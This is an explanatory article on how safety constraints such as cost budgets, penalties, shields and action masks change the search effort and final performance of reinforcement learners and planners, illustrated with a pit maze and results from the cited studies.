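# How safety constraints affect the search efficiency of goal-directed agents

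## What a safety constraint does to a search, and how efficiency is measured

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about a result. Examples include a route planner, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward), an optimiser that tunes the settings of a machine, and an AI system that proposes laboratory experiments. Each has to search for the actions that lead to its result. A safety constraint removes some of the options. This can shorten the search, because there is less to try, or lengthen it, because the quickest way to the goal may be among the options removed.

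A robot is looking for the exit of a maze with pits in the floor. The maze is a grid of cells, and the robot can move north, south, east or west. Some cells beside the pits are slippery. If the robot falls, the attempt ends and somebody has to carry it back to the entrance. Search is the whole process of finding a route. Exploration is the part of search in which the robot tries moves with unknown outcomes to learn what they do. The constraint is that the robot must avoid the pits, and the moves that obey this constraint make up the safe set.

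A safety gate checks a robot's proposed move before it reaches the motors, then allows it, blocks it, or replaces it with another. Some gates act earlier and give the robot a list of permitted moves to choose from. A gate can also wrongly block a harmless move. This error, called a false block, may remove the robot's only short way out.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the theory describes such problems as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) defines a CMDP by seven elements, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, H, P, r, c, b)$. In the maze, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of cells (the states) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of four moves (the actions). An episode is one attempt from the entrance and lasts at most $H$ steps. $P$ gives the probability that a move from one cell lands the robot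 in another, which accounts for slipping. The reward $r$ scores progress towards the exit, and the cost $c$ is 1 for entering a pit and 0 otherwise. The limit $b$ caps the total cost of an episode.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each cell and time step, the probability of each move. Write $V_r^\pi$ for the total reward that a policy earns on average over an episode, and $V_c^\pi$ for the total cost it runs up on average. The problem is then

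$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b .$$

A limit on the average number of violations still allows some to happen. A robot limited to an average of 0.02 falls per episode may fall twice in every hundred runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a reactor that must stay below a maximum temperature, where the limit keeps the expected cost low over many episodes but does not prohibit any single overheating. A rule that must hold at every step is stronger, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes, and a limit on the probability of any violation in a run is a third kind of constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint,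 some of which are related. The probability of at least one fall can never exceed the expected number of falls, so a limit on the expected number is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability.

### Gate, penalty and budget

A numerical example helps to distinguish the main devices. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 point for each step. A long, thirty-step route avoids the pits and earns 70 points. A short, ten-step route runs along a slippery ledge, where the robot falls in one run out of twenty. If we count all ten steps even when it falls, the short route earns $0.95 \times 100 - 10 = 85$ points on average.

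The simplest method is a penalty that subtracts $F$ points for each fall. The short route is then worth $85 - F/20$, which beats 70 for any $F$ below 300, so a robot that loses 100 points per fall still takes the ledge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that safety is not just negative reward, because an agent may accept a collision at −100 if it expects more reward elsewhere or if its estimates of value are poor. In *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks (lists of permitted actions) in chess, a finite penalty gives a soft constraint, and the best policy stops choosing forbidden moves altogether as the penalty grows without limit.

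With a cost budget of 0.02 falls per run, the best policy in the maze takes the ledge in 40% of runs and the long way round in the other 60%, and earns 76 points. No fixed penalty makes that mixture uniquely optimal, because below 300 the robot always takes the ledge, above 300 it never does, and at 300 both routes are equally good. Many algorithms still use penalties to solve budget problems. They can do this because, as Wachi and colleagues show, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values, as long as both discount the future at the same rate. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weight on cost until the budget holds, which in the maze means the weight stays around 300.

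| Rule | What the best policy does | Average points | Falls per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | ledge | 85 | 5 |
| Penalty of 100 per fall | ledge | 80, after the penalty | 5 |
| Penalty of 400 per fall | long route | 70 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.02 falls per run | ledge in 40% of runs | 76 | 2 |
| Gate that blocks the ledge | long route | 70 | 0 |

A gate and a penalty of 400 lead to the same route, but the penalised robot has to fall to find out where the penalties are. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives a related reason for considering penalties a fundamentally flawed method of learning. Whether an action is permitted is fixed and can be learned in one trial, while reward is noisy and takes many trials to learn, and a penalty combines the two into one signal.

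### Ways of counting the effort

"Fewer steps" can mean several things, and they do not always move together.

Theorists usually measure search efficiency by counting trials or episodes. Sample complexity is the number of trials an algorithm needs to find a near-best solution with a stated confidence. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) extended this definition, which had covered only reward, to include safety. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy must earn within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and exceed no cost limit by more than $\epsilon$. For problems without a sequence of states, where the learner tries options and then recommends one, *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2024) uses the expected number of trials before the learner stops.

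Regret adds up what the learner loses along the way. Over $K$ episodes, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$ and $V_r^*$ the reward of the best policy that the constraint allows,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_r^{*} - V_r^{\pi_k} \right).$$

Liu and colleagues also measure constraint violation, as the sum of $V_c^{\pi_k} - b$ over the episodes, or zero if that sum is negative. A cautious episode can therefore offset a reckless one. This offers little assurance for a robot that breaks when it falls, and other researchers add up only the amounts by which episodes exceed $b$.

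HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues say that low regret and low sample complexity are not directly related. In the maze with the gate on, a robot that spends fifty runs mapping corridors and earns nothing, then always takes the best allowed route, has a regret of 3,500 points. A robot that settles at once for a 68-point route has a regret of only 2,000 points after a thousand runs, but it never finds the best allowed route.

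Environment steps are the agent's individual moves. They matter because episodes differ in length. A run that ends in a pit after three moves uses few steps but also teaches very little. A planner with a map can search without moving, so its effort is measured in node expansions, each of which generates the successors of one state. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) finds that 0.5–2.5% of expansions go into reopening dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. Computing time is a separate measure, since a more sophisticated planner may expand fewer states but spend longer on each. This is presumably why *Online Speedup Learning for Optimal Planning* (2014) reports both the expanded states and the number of problems each planner solved in thirty minutes. It compares expanded states only on the problems that every configuration solved.

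The last measure is the number of tasks completed, which needs a measure of harm alongside it. For robots that run on general-purpose AI models, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts every run into harm, safe success or safe incomplete, and reports the shares of the first two. Both are needed because a robot that never moves would score zero for harm but complete no tasks.

If one move in four from every cell leads into a pit, a maze robot that picks its moves at random survives twenty moves in about three runs out of a thousand. With a gate that blocks those moves, it survives every run, so it probably needs far fewer episodes to reach the exit. But each episode is longer, the robot may take a route farther from the pits, every check takes time, and wrongly blocking a safe move in a narrow passage may stop the robot from reaching the exit.

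Experiments show the same splits. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a grid world similar to this one, with lava instead of pits and tiles on which the agent slips with probability 0.1. Their gate was a shield that a program computes from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. The gated agents earned high reward early in training, while the ungated agent reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava. Some effort remained, because the program had to work out the risk of every move in every cell before training began. The method still suits only small state spaces.

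Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, found the opposite trade-off. They compared their algorithm with an older one in simulations, including one of Martian terrain, where each algorithm had to discover which cells of a map are safe. Theirs is more conservative about adding new cells to the safe set and needs more steps, but it finished exploring the Martian terrain in 0.79 seconds against 10.73 for the older one, because the computation per update doesn't grow with the data collected. That is a clear gain on a robot with a slow processor, but it may be a loss where each step wears down the wheels. In early tests, Zhu and colleagues measured about 20 seconds for each call to a gate that ran on a general-purpose model. With ten or more calls per task, the checks alone took over three minutes, so they switched to faster models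 that return only a score or a choice.

### What the agent knows, when the rule binds, how strictly it binds

Whether a constraint helps depends largely on whether the agent knows it beforehand. Reboul and colleagues point out that a robot with a list of the forbidden moves faces a problem that is statistically ordinary learning. If it has to discover the list, each wrong guess can waste a whole episode. They prove that for the worst mazes any learner's regret over $T$ episodes reaches at least $\frac{H}{4}\min\{T, d-1\}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a move in a given cell. This loss stops growing once the robot has worked out the rule. Their setting is generous because each attempt reveals exactly how far the move lay from the boundary, while a real robot may learn only that it fell.

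In an intermediate case, the rule is clear but takes a lot of computation to apply. In civil engineering, for example, each action refines a design, and checking whether the new design meets the project's constraints can require extensive simulation.

Timing matters too. An end-of-time constraint binds only the final answer, so the robot may practise in a simulator, fall as often as it likes, and then submit a safe route. An anytime constraint binds during the search as well, as when the robot practises among real pits. Carlsson and colleagues illustrate the difference with energy limits. An engineer can search for a policy on powerful hardware and deploy it on a low-energy device, or can run the search on the low-energy device itself. For a given problem, their lower bound on the number of trials is never smaller under the anytime version, because the learner has fewer ways to gather information.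 (Their anytime rule, like a CMDP's limit, binds in expectation.)

The remaining choice is whether to tolerate small violations. Under relaxed feasibility the final policy may exceed the limit by a margin $\epsilon$, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed it at all. With a limit of 0.02 falls and a margin of 0.01, a relaxed solution could take the ledge in 60% of runs, compared with 40% for a strict one. The slack, or Slater constant, $\zeta = \max_\pi (b - V_c^\pi)$, measures how far the safest available policy stays below the limit. In the maze the long route never leads to a fall, so the slack is the full 0.02. Strict feasibility provably requires extra episodes, and more of them as the slack shrinks.

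### A worse answer or a slower search

People who say that safety reduces performance may mean that the best allowed solution is worse than the best solution overall, or that the agent takes longer to find the best solution available to it. In the maze, the gate permanently lowers the best possible score from 85 points to 70, but the gated robot may still find its 70-point route much sooner than an ungated robot would find the ledge.

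The choice of baseline can blur the difference between how quickly an agent learns and how much reward it loses to the constraint. Regret against the best allowed policy measures only the learning. Measured against the best unconstrained policy, a gated robot would show a loss of 15,000 points after a thousand runs however quickly it learned. Murali and colleagues prove their near-optimality result against the best policy inside the safe space, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost to the constraint.

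An efficiency measure can also leave out what a constraint saves. In *Where to Search*, Song (2025) treats the constraint as a "safety envelope", the set of permitted transitions, and scores how reachable a goal is by the sum $\sum_n N_n p^n$, where $N_n$ is the number of permitted routes of length $n$ and $p$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Tightening the envelope removes routes and can lengthen the shortest one, so the goal becomes harder to reach. But the sum counts only routes that reach the goal and omits runs that end in a pit. A gate that blocks only the pits would therefore leave the score unchanged, even if it saved the robot hundreds of falls.

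*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated air hockey and drone flight to compare a standard learner without constraints to the same learner with a safety layer, which adjusts actions near a boundary. On the drone task, and on a flat version of air hockey in which the agent controls acceleration, the unconstrained learner's final policy still broke the rules and scored higher for it, so the constraint lowered the final score. When the agent controlled velocity instead, the best policy was safe anyway. The learning curves with the safety layer were generally better than or comparable to those without it, although an earlier version of the layer had slowed the start of training. In the hardest task, with a full robot arm, the learner without constraint information never learned to play, so the constraint's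 effect on the final score could not be calculated.

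## Removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses

Removing unsafe actions can reduce an agent's search effort. Suppose an agent has 10 actions at every step and the shortest path to its goal takes 6 steps. There are $10^6$, or 1,000,000, sequences of that length. If a safety gate removes 3 actions at every step, $7^6$, or 117,649, sequences remain, so an agent that tries them blindly has less than an eighth as many to try.

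That saving depends on the goal staying 6 steps away. If the gate blocks the shortest route and the next best one takes 7 steps, there are $7^7$, or 823,543, sequences to try, and most of the saving is gone. If it takes 8 steps, there are 5,764,801, almost six times as many as without the gate.

Write $b$ for the number of actions and $d$ for the length of the shortest solution without the gate, and $b'$ and $d'$ for the same quantities with it. The gate shrinks the search when $(b')^{d'} < b^d$, that is, when

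$$\frac{d'}{d} < \frac{\log b}{\log b'} .$$

Going from 10 actions to 7 gives a ratio of 1.18, so the safe solution can be up to 18% longer before the gate increases search effort. Removing one action allows a safe solution less than 5% longer, while removing eight allows one more than three times as long. The worst gate for search effort is therefore one that bans very few actions but happens to ban the shortcut.

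These counts describe an agent that searches without guidance. A planner that notices when two routes lead to the same cell tries far fewer sequences, and a learner can use the reward to guide its search, so real savings and losses are probably smaller. The counts also assume that an attempt continues after an unsafe action. If each of the three banned actions ended the attempt, an agent that never repeated a fatal sequence would need 58,824 fatal attempts and 117,649 safe ones to try every possibility. The gate would then prevent all 58,824 accidents but save only a third of the attempts. It also couldn't force a detour, because no route to the goal would include a fatal action.

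### Computing the list of safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how a program can work out before training which actions to remove. Their "preemptive shield" limits the learner to a list of safe actions.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The learner must find out how to keep the heater's energy use low without knowing in advance how that use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

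The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". Part of the tank's rule reads

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

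The last clause requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and a matching clause (left out here) covers opening. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads each observation and action and moves to an error state as soon as the sequence breaks the rule. This works for rules of the form "something bad never happens", because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

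The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. For the tank, this model covers the water level and the limits on flow, and leaves out energy use. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real tank might do.

The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. One player represents the environment and picks what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction. The other represents the agent and picks an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches the error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

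To solve the game, the program looks for the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent's side can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with every state except the error state. It deletes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way of staying inside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. If $\delta(g, l, a)$ is the state that follows when the game is in state $g$, the environment shows observation $l$ and the agent takes action $a$, the list of allowed actions is

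$$\{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

In the tank, this list leaves out "open" whenever the level is above 93 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3. The learner is never shown these two limits and uses no trials to find them.

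Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks as little as the abstraction permits, a property they call minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player in the game can force a violation after it. So in at least one possible environment consistent with the abstraction and everything the learner has seen, taking that action brings some chance of a violation no matter what the learner does later. A shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

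The proof depends on the abstraction, though. If the pipe never delivered more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve would be safe at any level up to 96 litres, and the blocks at 94, 95 and 96 would be false blocks. A more accurate model of the pipe would remove them.

Shielding also preserves the usual convergence guarantees of learning algorithms. An environment with a shield is another decision process with fewer actions, so an algorithm that would eventually find the best policy in an ordinary environment still finds the best policy that the shield allows. For this to hold, the learner may need to see some of the shield's memory, such as how long ago the valve last switched. The guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes, which has to be measured in experiments.

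### Learning curves with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without a shield in four kinds of task. In the water tank, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy either way, but significantly faster with the shield. A simulated car that had to drive around a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of the run. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface for oxygen and made no difference to the score. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the tasks for which they report a time.

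The evidence for giving the agent a list of allowed actions is weaker than it looks, because most of the learning curves come from a variant in which the learner chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. Shielded robots also tended to learn faster in two grid worlds, but there the learner could update its estimates for up to four actions per step instead of one. Some of the gain may come from these extra updates rather than from having fewer actions to choose from.

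Pranger and Könighofer tested lists of allowed actions directly. Their shields handle chance, which the tank's shield treats as an opponent. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, a program computes the risk

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of an eventual accident from there, assuming the agent plays as safely as it can. The list contains the actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it contains the least risky action available, so the agent always has a move.

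In the lava grid, the early gain in reward appeared with both thresholds tested, 0.01 and 0.001. Shielding made a larger difference in a second grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 when caught and lost 0.01 per step. With a shield that assumed the worst possible behaviour from the opponent and allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without the shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent, and its average reward over Pranger and Könighofer's five runs remained low.

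It is unclear how much of this is faster learning. A shielded agent's reward curve reflects both the agent and the shield, and even an agent that has learned nothing scores better when it cannot crash. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same shield to an agent trained without it and compare the results.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake. The shield estimated the probability of a collision over the next few moves for each corridor at the next crossing, and blocked the corridors that were too risky. One group of learners trained without a shield, and another trained with a strict shield that blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 0.01.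 Two more groups trained with an "informed" shield, which also subtracts 100 points for each blocked action so that the learner finds out which actions are blocked. One informed shield was strict and the other tolerated a risk of up to 0.5.

All the shielded learners earned more reward during training. After 270,000 training steps, each learner played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with a strict one. The table gives the wins for agents whose reward encouraged them to attack the other snake.

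| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, informed | 776 | 919 |
| Loose, informed | 741 | 925 |

With the strict shield on, the learner that had trained without it won 913 games, and the learner that had trained with it won 906. So the higher reward in training seems to have come mostly from the shield preventing collisions, and the shield did little to improve what the agent learned in this game. Training with the shield still led to fewer crashes, which matters a great deal if each crash breaks a robot.

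### Masks against penalties

Stronger evidence that fewer options speed up learning comes from action masking, which applies a list of permitted actions inside the learner's own neural network. The network gives each action a score $l_i$, and the learner picks action $i$ with probability

$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} .$$

A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. With four actions and equal scores, each action has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is forbidden, its probability falls to practically zero and the other three each rise to about 0.33.

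Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that the mask also changes what the network learns. In their example, the learner picks the first of four actions and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four actions' scores in proportion to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the proportions are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's score does not change. They prove that this is a correct learning update for the masked policy.

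The next experiment compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources. Each command specifies a unit's position on the map, an action type and a target. The largest map has about 3 billion possible commands, but usually only two positions hold a unit the agent can use. Each learner either had invalid positions masked or lost between 0 and 1 points for each invalid command. Each had 500,000 steps to reach an average score of 40, and the results are averages over four runs.

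| Map | Chance that a random position holds a usable unit | Training needed with a mask | Best result with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 9% | reached 40 after 14% of training |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 11% | average score 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 11% | average score 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 18% | average score 0.5 |

A well-chosen penalty worked almost as well as the mask on the smallest map, but every penalty failed on the three larger maps. On the 10 × 10 map, the learner with a mask earned its first reward within about 250 steps, while the penalised learners took between 8,000 and 17,000. Learners given the largest penalty did particularly badly. They stopped giving invalid commands, but they seem to have been discouraged from trying anything else.

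Invalid commands do nothing in this game, so masking them could never block a useful move or force a detour. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of choosing from fewer actions, but it doesn't measure the efficiency lost when a mask blocks useful moves.

The saving in training seems to come from more than avoiding invalid tries. In a further condition, learners chose from the masked list but updated their networks as if there were no mask. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training to reach the target, compared with 18% for learners using the full method, even though neither group could pick an invalid position.

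Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose the maze robot also had a "climb" action that was useful only at a ladder near the exit. Climbing achieves nothing in the corridors, and each failed attempt lowers the action's score. Because the same network chooses the robot's moves in every cell, the score also falls at the ladder, which the robot has not yet reached. By the time it gets there, it has practically stopped trying to climb.

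They prove a bound on this effect for a simplified network, in which fixed features describe each state and the scores are linear in those features. Let $s^*$ be an unvisited state in which action $a$ is valid, and $n$ the number of actions. After $T$ updates,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n} .$$

The quantity $K_T$ grows with every update that makes $a$ less likely in the states the agent visits, and it grows faster the more those states resemble $s^*$, so the probability of the useful action shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the invalid action is strictly worse than the best valid one in every state the agent has visited. A common remedy is to add a bonus for varied choices, which keeps this probability above a minimum but makes the agent spend more trials on useless actions.

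Measurements in *Craftax*, a survival game with 43 actions, fit the theory. The game's "descend" action works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from 0.023 at the start to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. One network reached a return of 1.0 after 63% of its training with a mask and 84% without one, but the size of that gap is uncertain because there were only four runs each, with a spread of more than 10 percentage points either way. A recurrent network reached the same return after 16% of its training with a mask and 29% without one.

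Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so stepping into lava is invalid, just as climbing without a ladder is. Their result is therefore more relevant to safety than the one from the strategy game. But it still applies only to actions that are never worth taking where they are forbidden. The slippery ledge in the maze doesn't meet this condition, because it is faster on average than the safe route.

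The final scores also differ less than the training times. In *Craftax*, the best network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without. An unmasked learner can apparently recover once it has visited enough staircases, but this takes a great deal of training.

### Tasks in which a shield helps little or hurts

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see exactly where it is. Their shield tracks every position the agent might occupy and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. Rewards were rare, so an agent that crashed early learned almost nothing from the attempt.

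In a maze of hidden traps called *Obstacle*, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it wandered into the exit after about 47 steps. Each attempt took longer but ended with a reward that the learner could use, and training converged much faster.

Carr and colleagues tested whether the shield helped only by telling the agent more about its surroundings. They gave an agent without a shield two extra inputs, its possible positions and the actions that the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent that received only its raw observations still did far better. At least in *Obstacle*, the benefit came from removing the unsafe actions, and information about them was a poor substitute.

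The benefit was much smaller in *Evade*, in which the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. An agent that moved at random reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and training improved only slightly. The shield rarely blocked a move, and the moves it blocked would seldom have led to a collision. Shields prevent harm but do not guide the agent towards the goal, so they do little to make search more efficient when the goal is hard to find and accidents are rare.

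In *Refuel*, the shield could hurt performance. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and how far each move will take it is uncertain. When the rover is about to go too far from a charging station, the shield sends it back to recharge, and it may need several attempts to get across. Without a shield, the rover took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. When Carr and colleagues cut the episodes very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal and the unshielded one scored higher, though it sometimes ran out of energy on the way. The gap faded as they allowed longer episodes.

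The detour from the branching arithmetic also occurred in this experiment. The safe route took more steps than the risky one, so a step limit that was more than enough for the risky route was too low for the safe one. This suggests that anyone who adds a shield to a task should also check that the step limit is still high enough.

The effect of a shield also depends on the learner and the task. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see its exact position, the same algorithm quickly found the best policy in all six tasks without a shield. DQN and its variant DDQN, two common algorithms that learn from individual steps, struggled to find the best policy in one of the tasks even with a shield. They may have had too little data to learn how to use the shield's position estimates.

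### When the gate comes off after training

Using a shield only in training can save effort there but leave the agent weaker once the shield is removed. In the *Snake* experiments, learners trained with a shield won between 698 and 776 of 1,000 games without it, while the learner trained without one won 870. Subtracting points for blocked actions helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty fell on moves that might cause a collision several steps later, and that this is harder to learn from than the collision itself.

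Agents trained with a mask can also do worse without it. The *Craftax* agent's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when its mask was removed. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that the network never had to learn which actions were valid, because the mask had always decided that. The scores of Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game agents fell less, from an average of 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest.

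One way to reduce the loss is to have the network learn the mask itself. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict the mask as well as play the game, then used its predictions in place of the real mask. This agent scored 43.2 in *Craftax*, slightly below the 43.9 of an agent that had never had a mask, so masking reduced the training needed but did not produce a better final agent.

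Carr and colleagues instead removed the shield gradually, lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0 while the agent kept learning. Over 5,000 training episodes, agents that never had a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, compared with 1,867 for agents that lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes and 27 for agents that lost it gradually. After training, the counts were 1,023, 502 and 5, respectively. The results probably differ from those in *Snake* because these agents kept learning after the shield was gone, whereas Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and tested the policy without further training.

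### The model behind the list

Removing unsafe actions in advance requires a usable model of what is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to determine which actions are safe in each state.

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield's model does not need to include rewards or how likely each event is. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model may include events that never happen, as long as it includes every event that does. If the rule also requires that the goal stay reachable, the model needs the exact set of possible events, since an imaginary event could make the goal seem reachable when it is not. If the model does not meet these requirements, the guarantee generally fails. The water-tank shield has the same limit, because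 its game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent's side.

Writing the model takes time. Pranger and Könighofer say it usually requires expertise in a specialised modelling language, which many reinforcement learning researchers don't have. Their library generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds, and they plan to extend this to robot simulators. For other environments, someone still has to decide which details matter for safety.

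Shields also take time to compute. Those that Carr and colleagues used took between 2 seconds, for a task with 37 states, and 167 seconds, for one with nearly 6,000. Könighofer and colleagues cite a shield for a game of similar size to *Snake* that took about 6 hours to compute in advance, looking only 10 steps ahead. They avoid this long computation by calculating risks during play, while the snake is travelling to the next crossing, and only for positions it could reach. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, and 20 steps took up to about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method works only for agents that have some time between decisions.

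If no model exists, the agent can try to learn one as it goes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm that records the agent's histories and merges those that appear to lead to the same situation. If a move caused an accident after one history, the shield also blocks it after similar ones, so it can rule out some moves the agent has never tried. The shield allows moves when there is no evidence about them, because blocking every unknown move would stop the agent from exploring.

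The shield was tested on seven tasks, with 30 runs each. It reduced the number of training episodes with accidents or other unwanted behaviour in all seven, by about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20% (from 6,996 to 5,623) in a small grid world with a second robot. Because the shield learns from accidents, it cannot prevent the ones it learns from.

The shielded agent needed fewer episodes to reach a given reward in the water tank and in a taxi game, but it needed more steps in the grid world and in a 3D task where a robot has to stay on the pavement. Waga and colleagues attribute the extra steps to longer episodes. An agent that doesn't fail early stays in each episode longer, so it gets through fewer episodes in the same number of steps.

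The final policies were also worse in those two tasks. In the grid world, the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and the share of test episodes without an accident fell from 80% to 73%. This probably happened because the algorithm merged histories it should have kept separate, so the shield blocked safe and useful moves. In the taxi game, by contrast, the share of accident-free episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

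Training took more wall-clock time on every task. In the grid world it went from 3 minutes to 76, because the program kept rebuilding its model and its shield. Car racing went from about 2 hours to 3.5. Waga and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable for training that can run overnight. It would be harder to justify in a simulator that needs little compute, where an agent can crash thousands of times with almost no consequences.

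## Avoiding states from which there is no way back

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't move a box out of a corner, so pushing one into a corner without a target makes the puzzle unsolvable. The game doesn't stop, though, and the player can go on pushing the other boxes for hundreds of moves.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. A planner with a model of the game keeps expanding states reachable from the dead end, even though none of them can lead to the goal. An agent acting in the world wastes the rest of its run and often needs a person to reset the environment. A constraint that keeps the agent out of dead ends avoids this waste, but it requires identifying them first. A shield does this in advance from a model, while many agents have to do it during the search,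 under time pressure or without a model.

### Search effort lost in dead ends

Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) measured this waste in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, using 12 × 12 Sokoban boards with four boxes. Their planners used neural networks, trained on about 500,000 solved examples, to judge how close each state was to a solution. One planner used best-first search, which always expands the state that looks closest. In 128 searches it ran into dead ends 18 times and used 4,431 nodes in them, about 246 each time. In one search, expanding two dead-end states led to over 300 further nodes, and the planner used up its budget without finding a solution.

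The network was a poor guide here because every training example ended in success, so nothing in its training taught it to give dead ends low scores. Calculating whether a state is a dead end can also be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

On the same boards, a planner that proposes positions up to eight moves away entered only 3 dead ends and searched 118 nodes in them. It checks whether a second network can reach each position it proposes. When a box is stuck in a corner, the planner tends to propose a position in which the box is free again. No moves lead to that position, so the planner abandons the branch.

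Neither planner had a safety rule. A ban on pushing a box into a corner without a target would remove the simplest dead ends with almost no computation and without forcing a detour.

A planner can also work out for itself which actions to forbid. PR2, the planner presented in *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023), handles problems in which an action can have several outcomes, such as a drive that may end with a flat tyre. It looks for a plan that keeps the goal reachable whatever happens. When PR2 hits a dead end, it drops facts about that state one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still describe a dead end. It then works backwards to find every action that could lead there, and forbids those actions in all states that share the relevant facts. One dead end can therefore rule out many states. These bans never remove a valid plan, because a valid plan can't risk a dead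 end.

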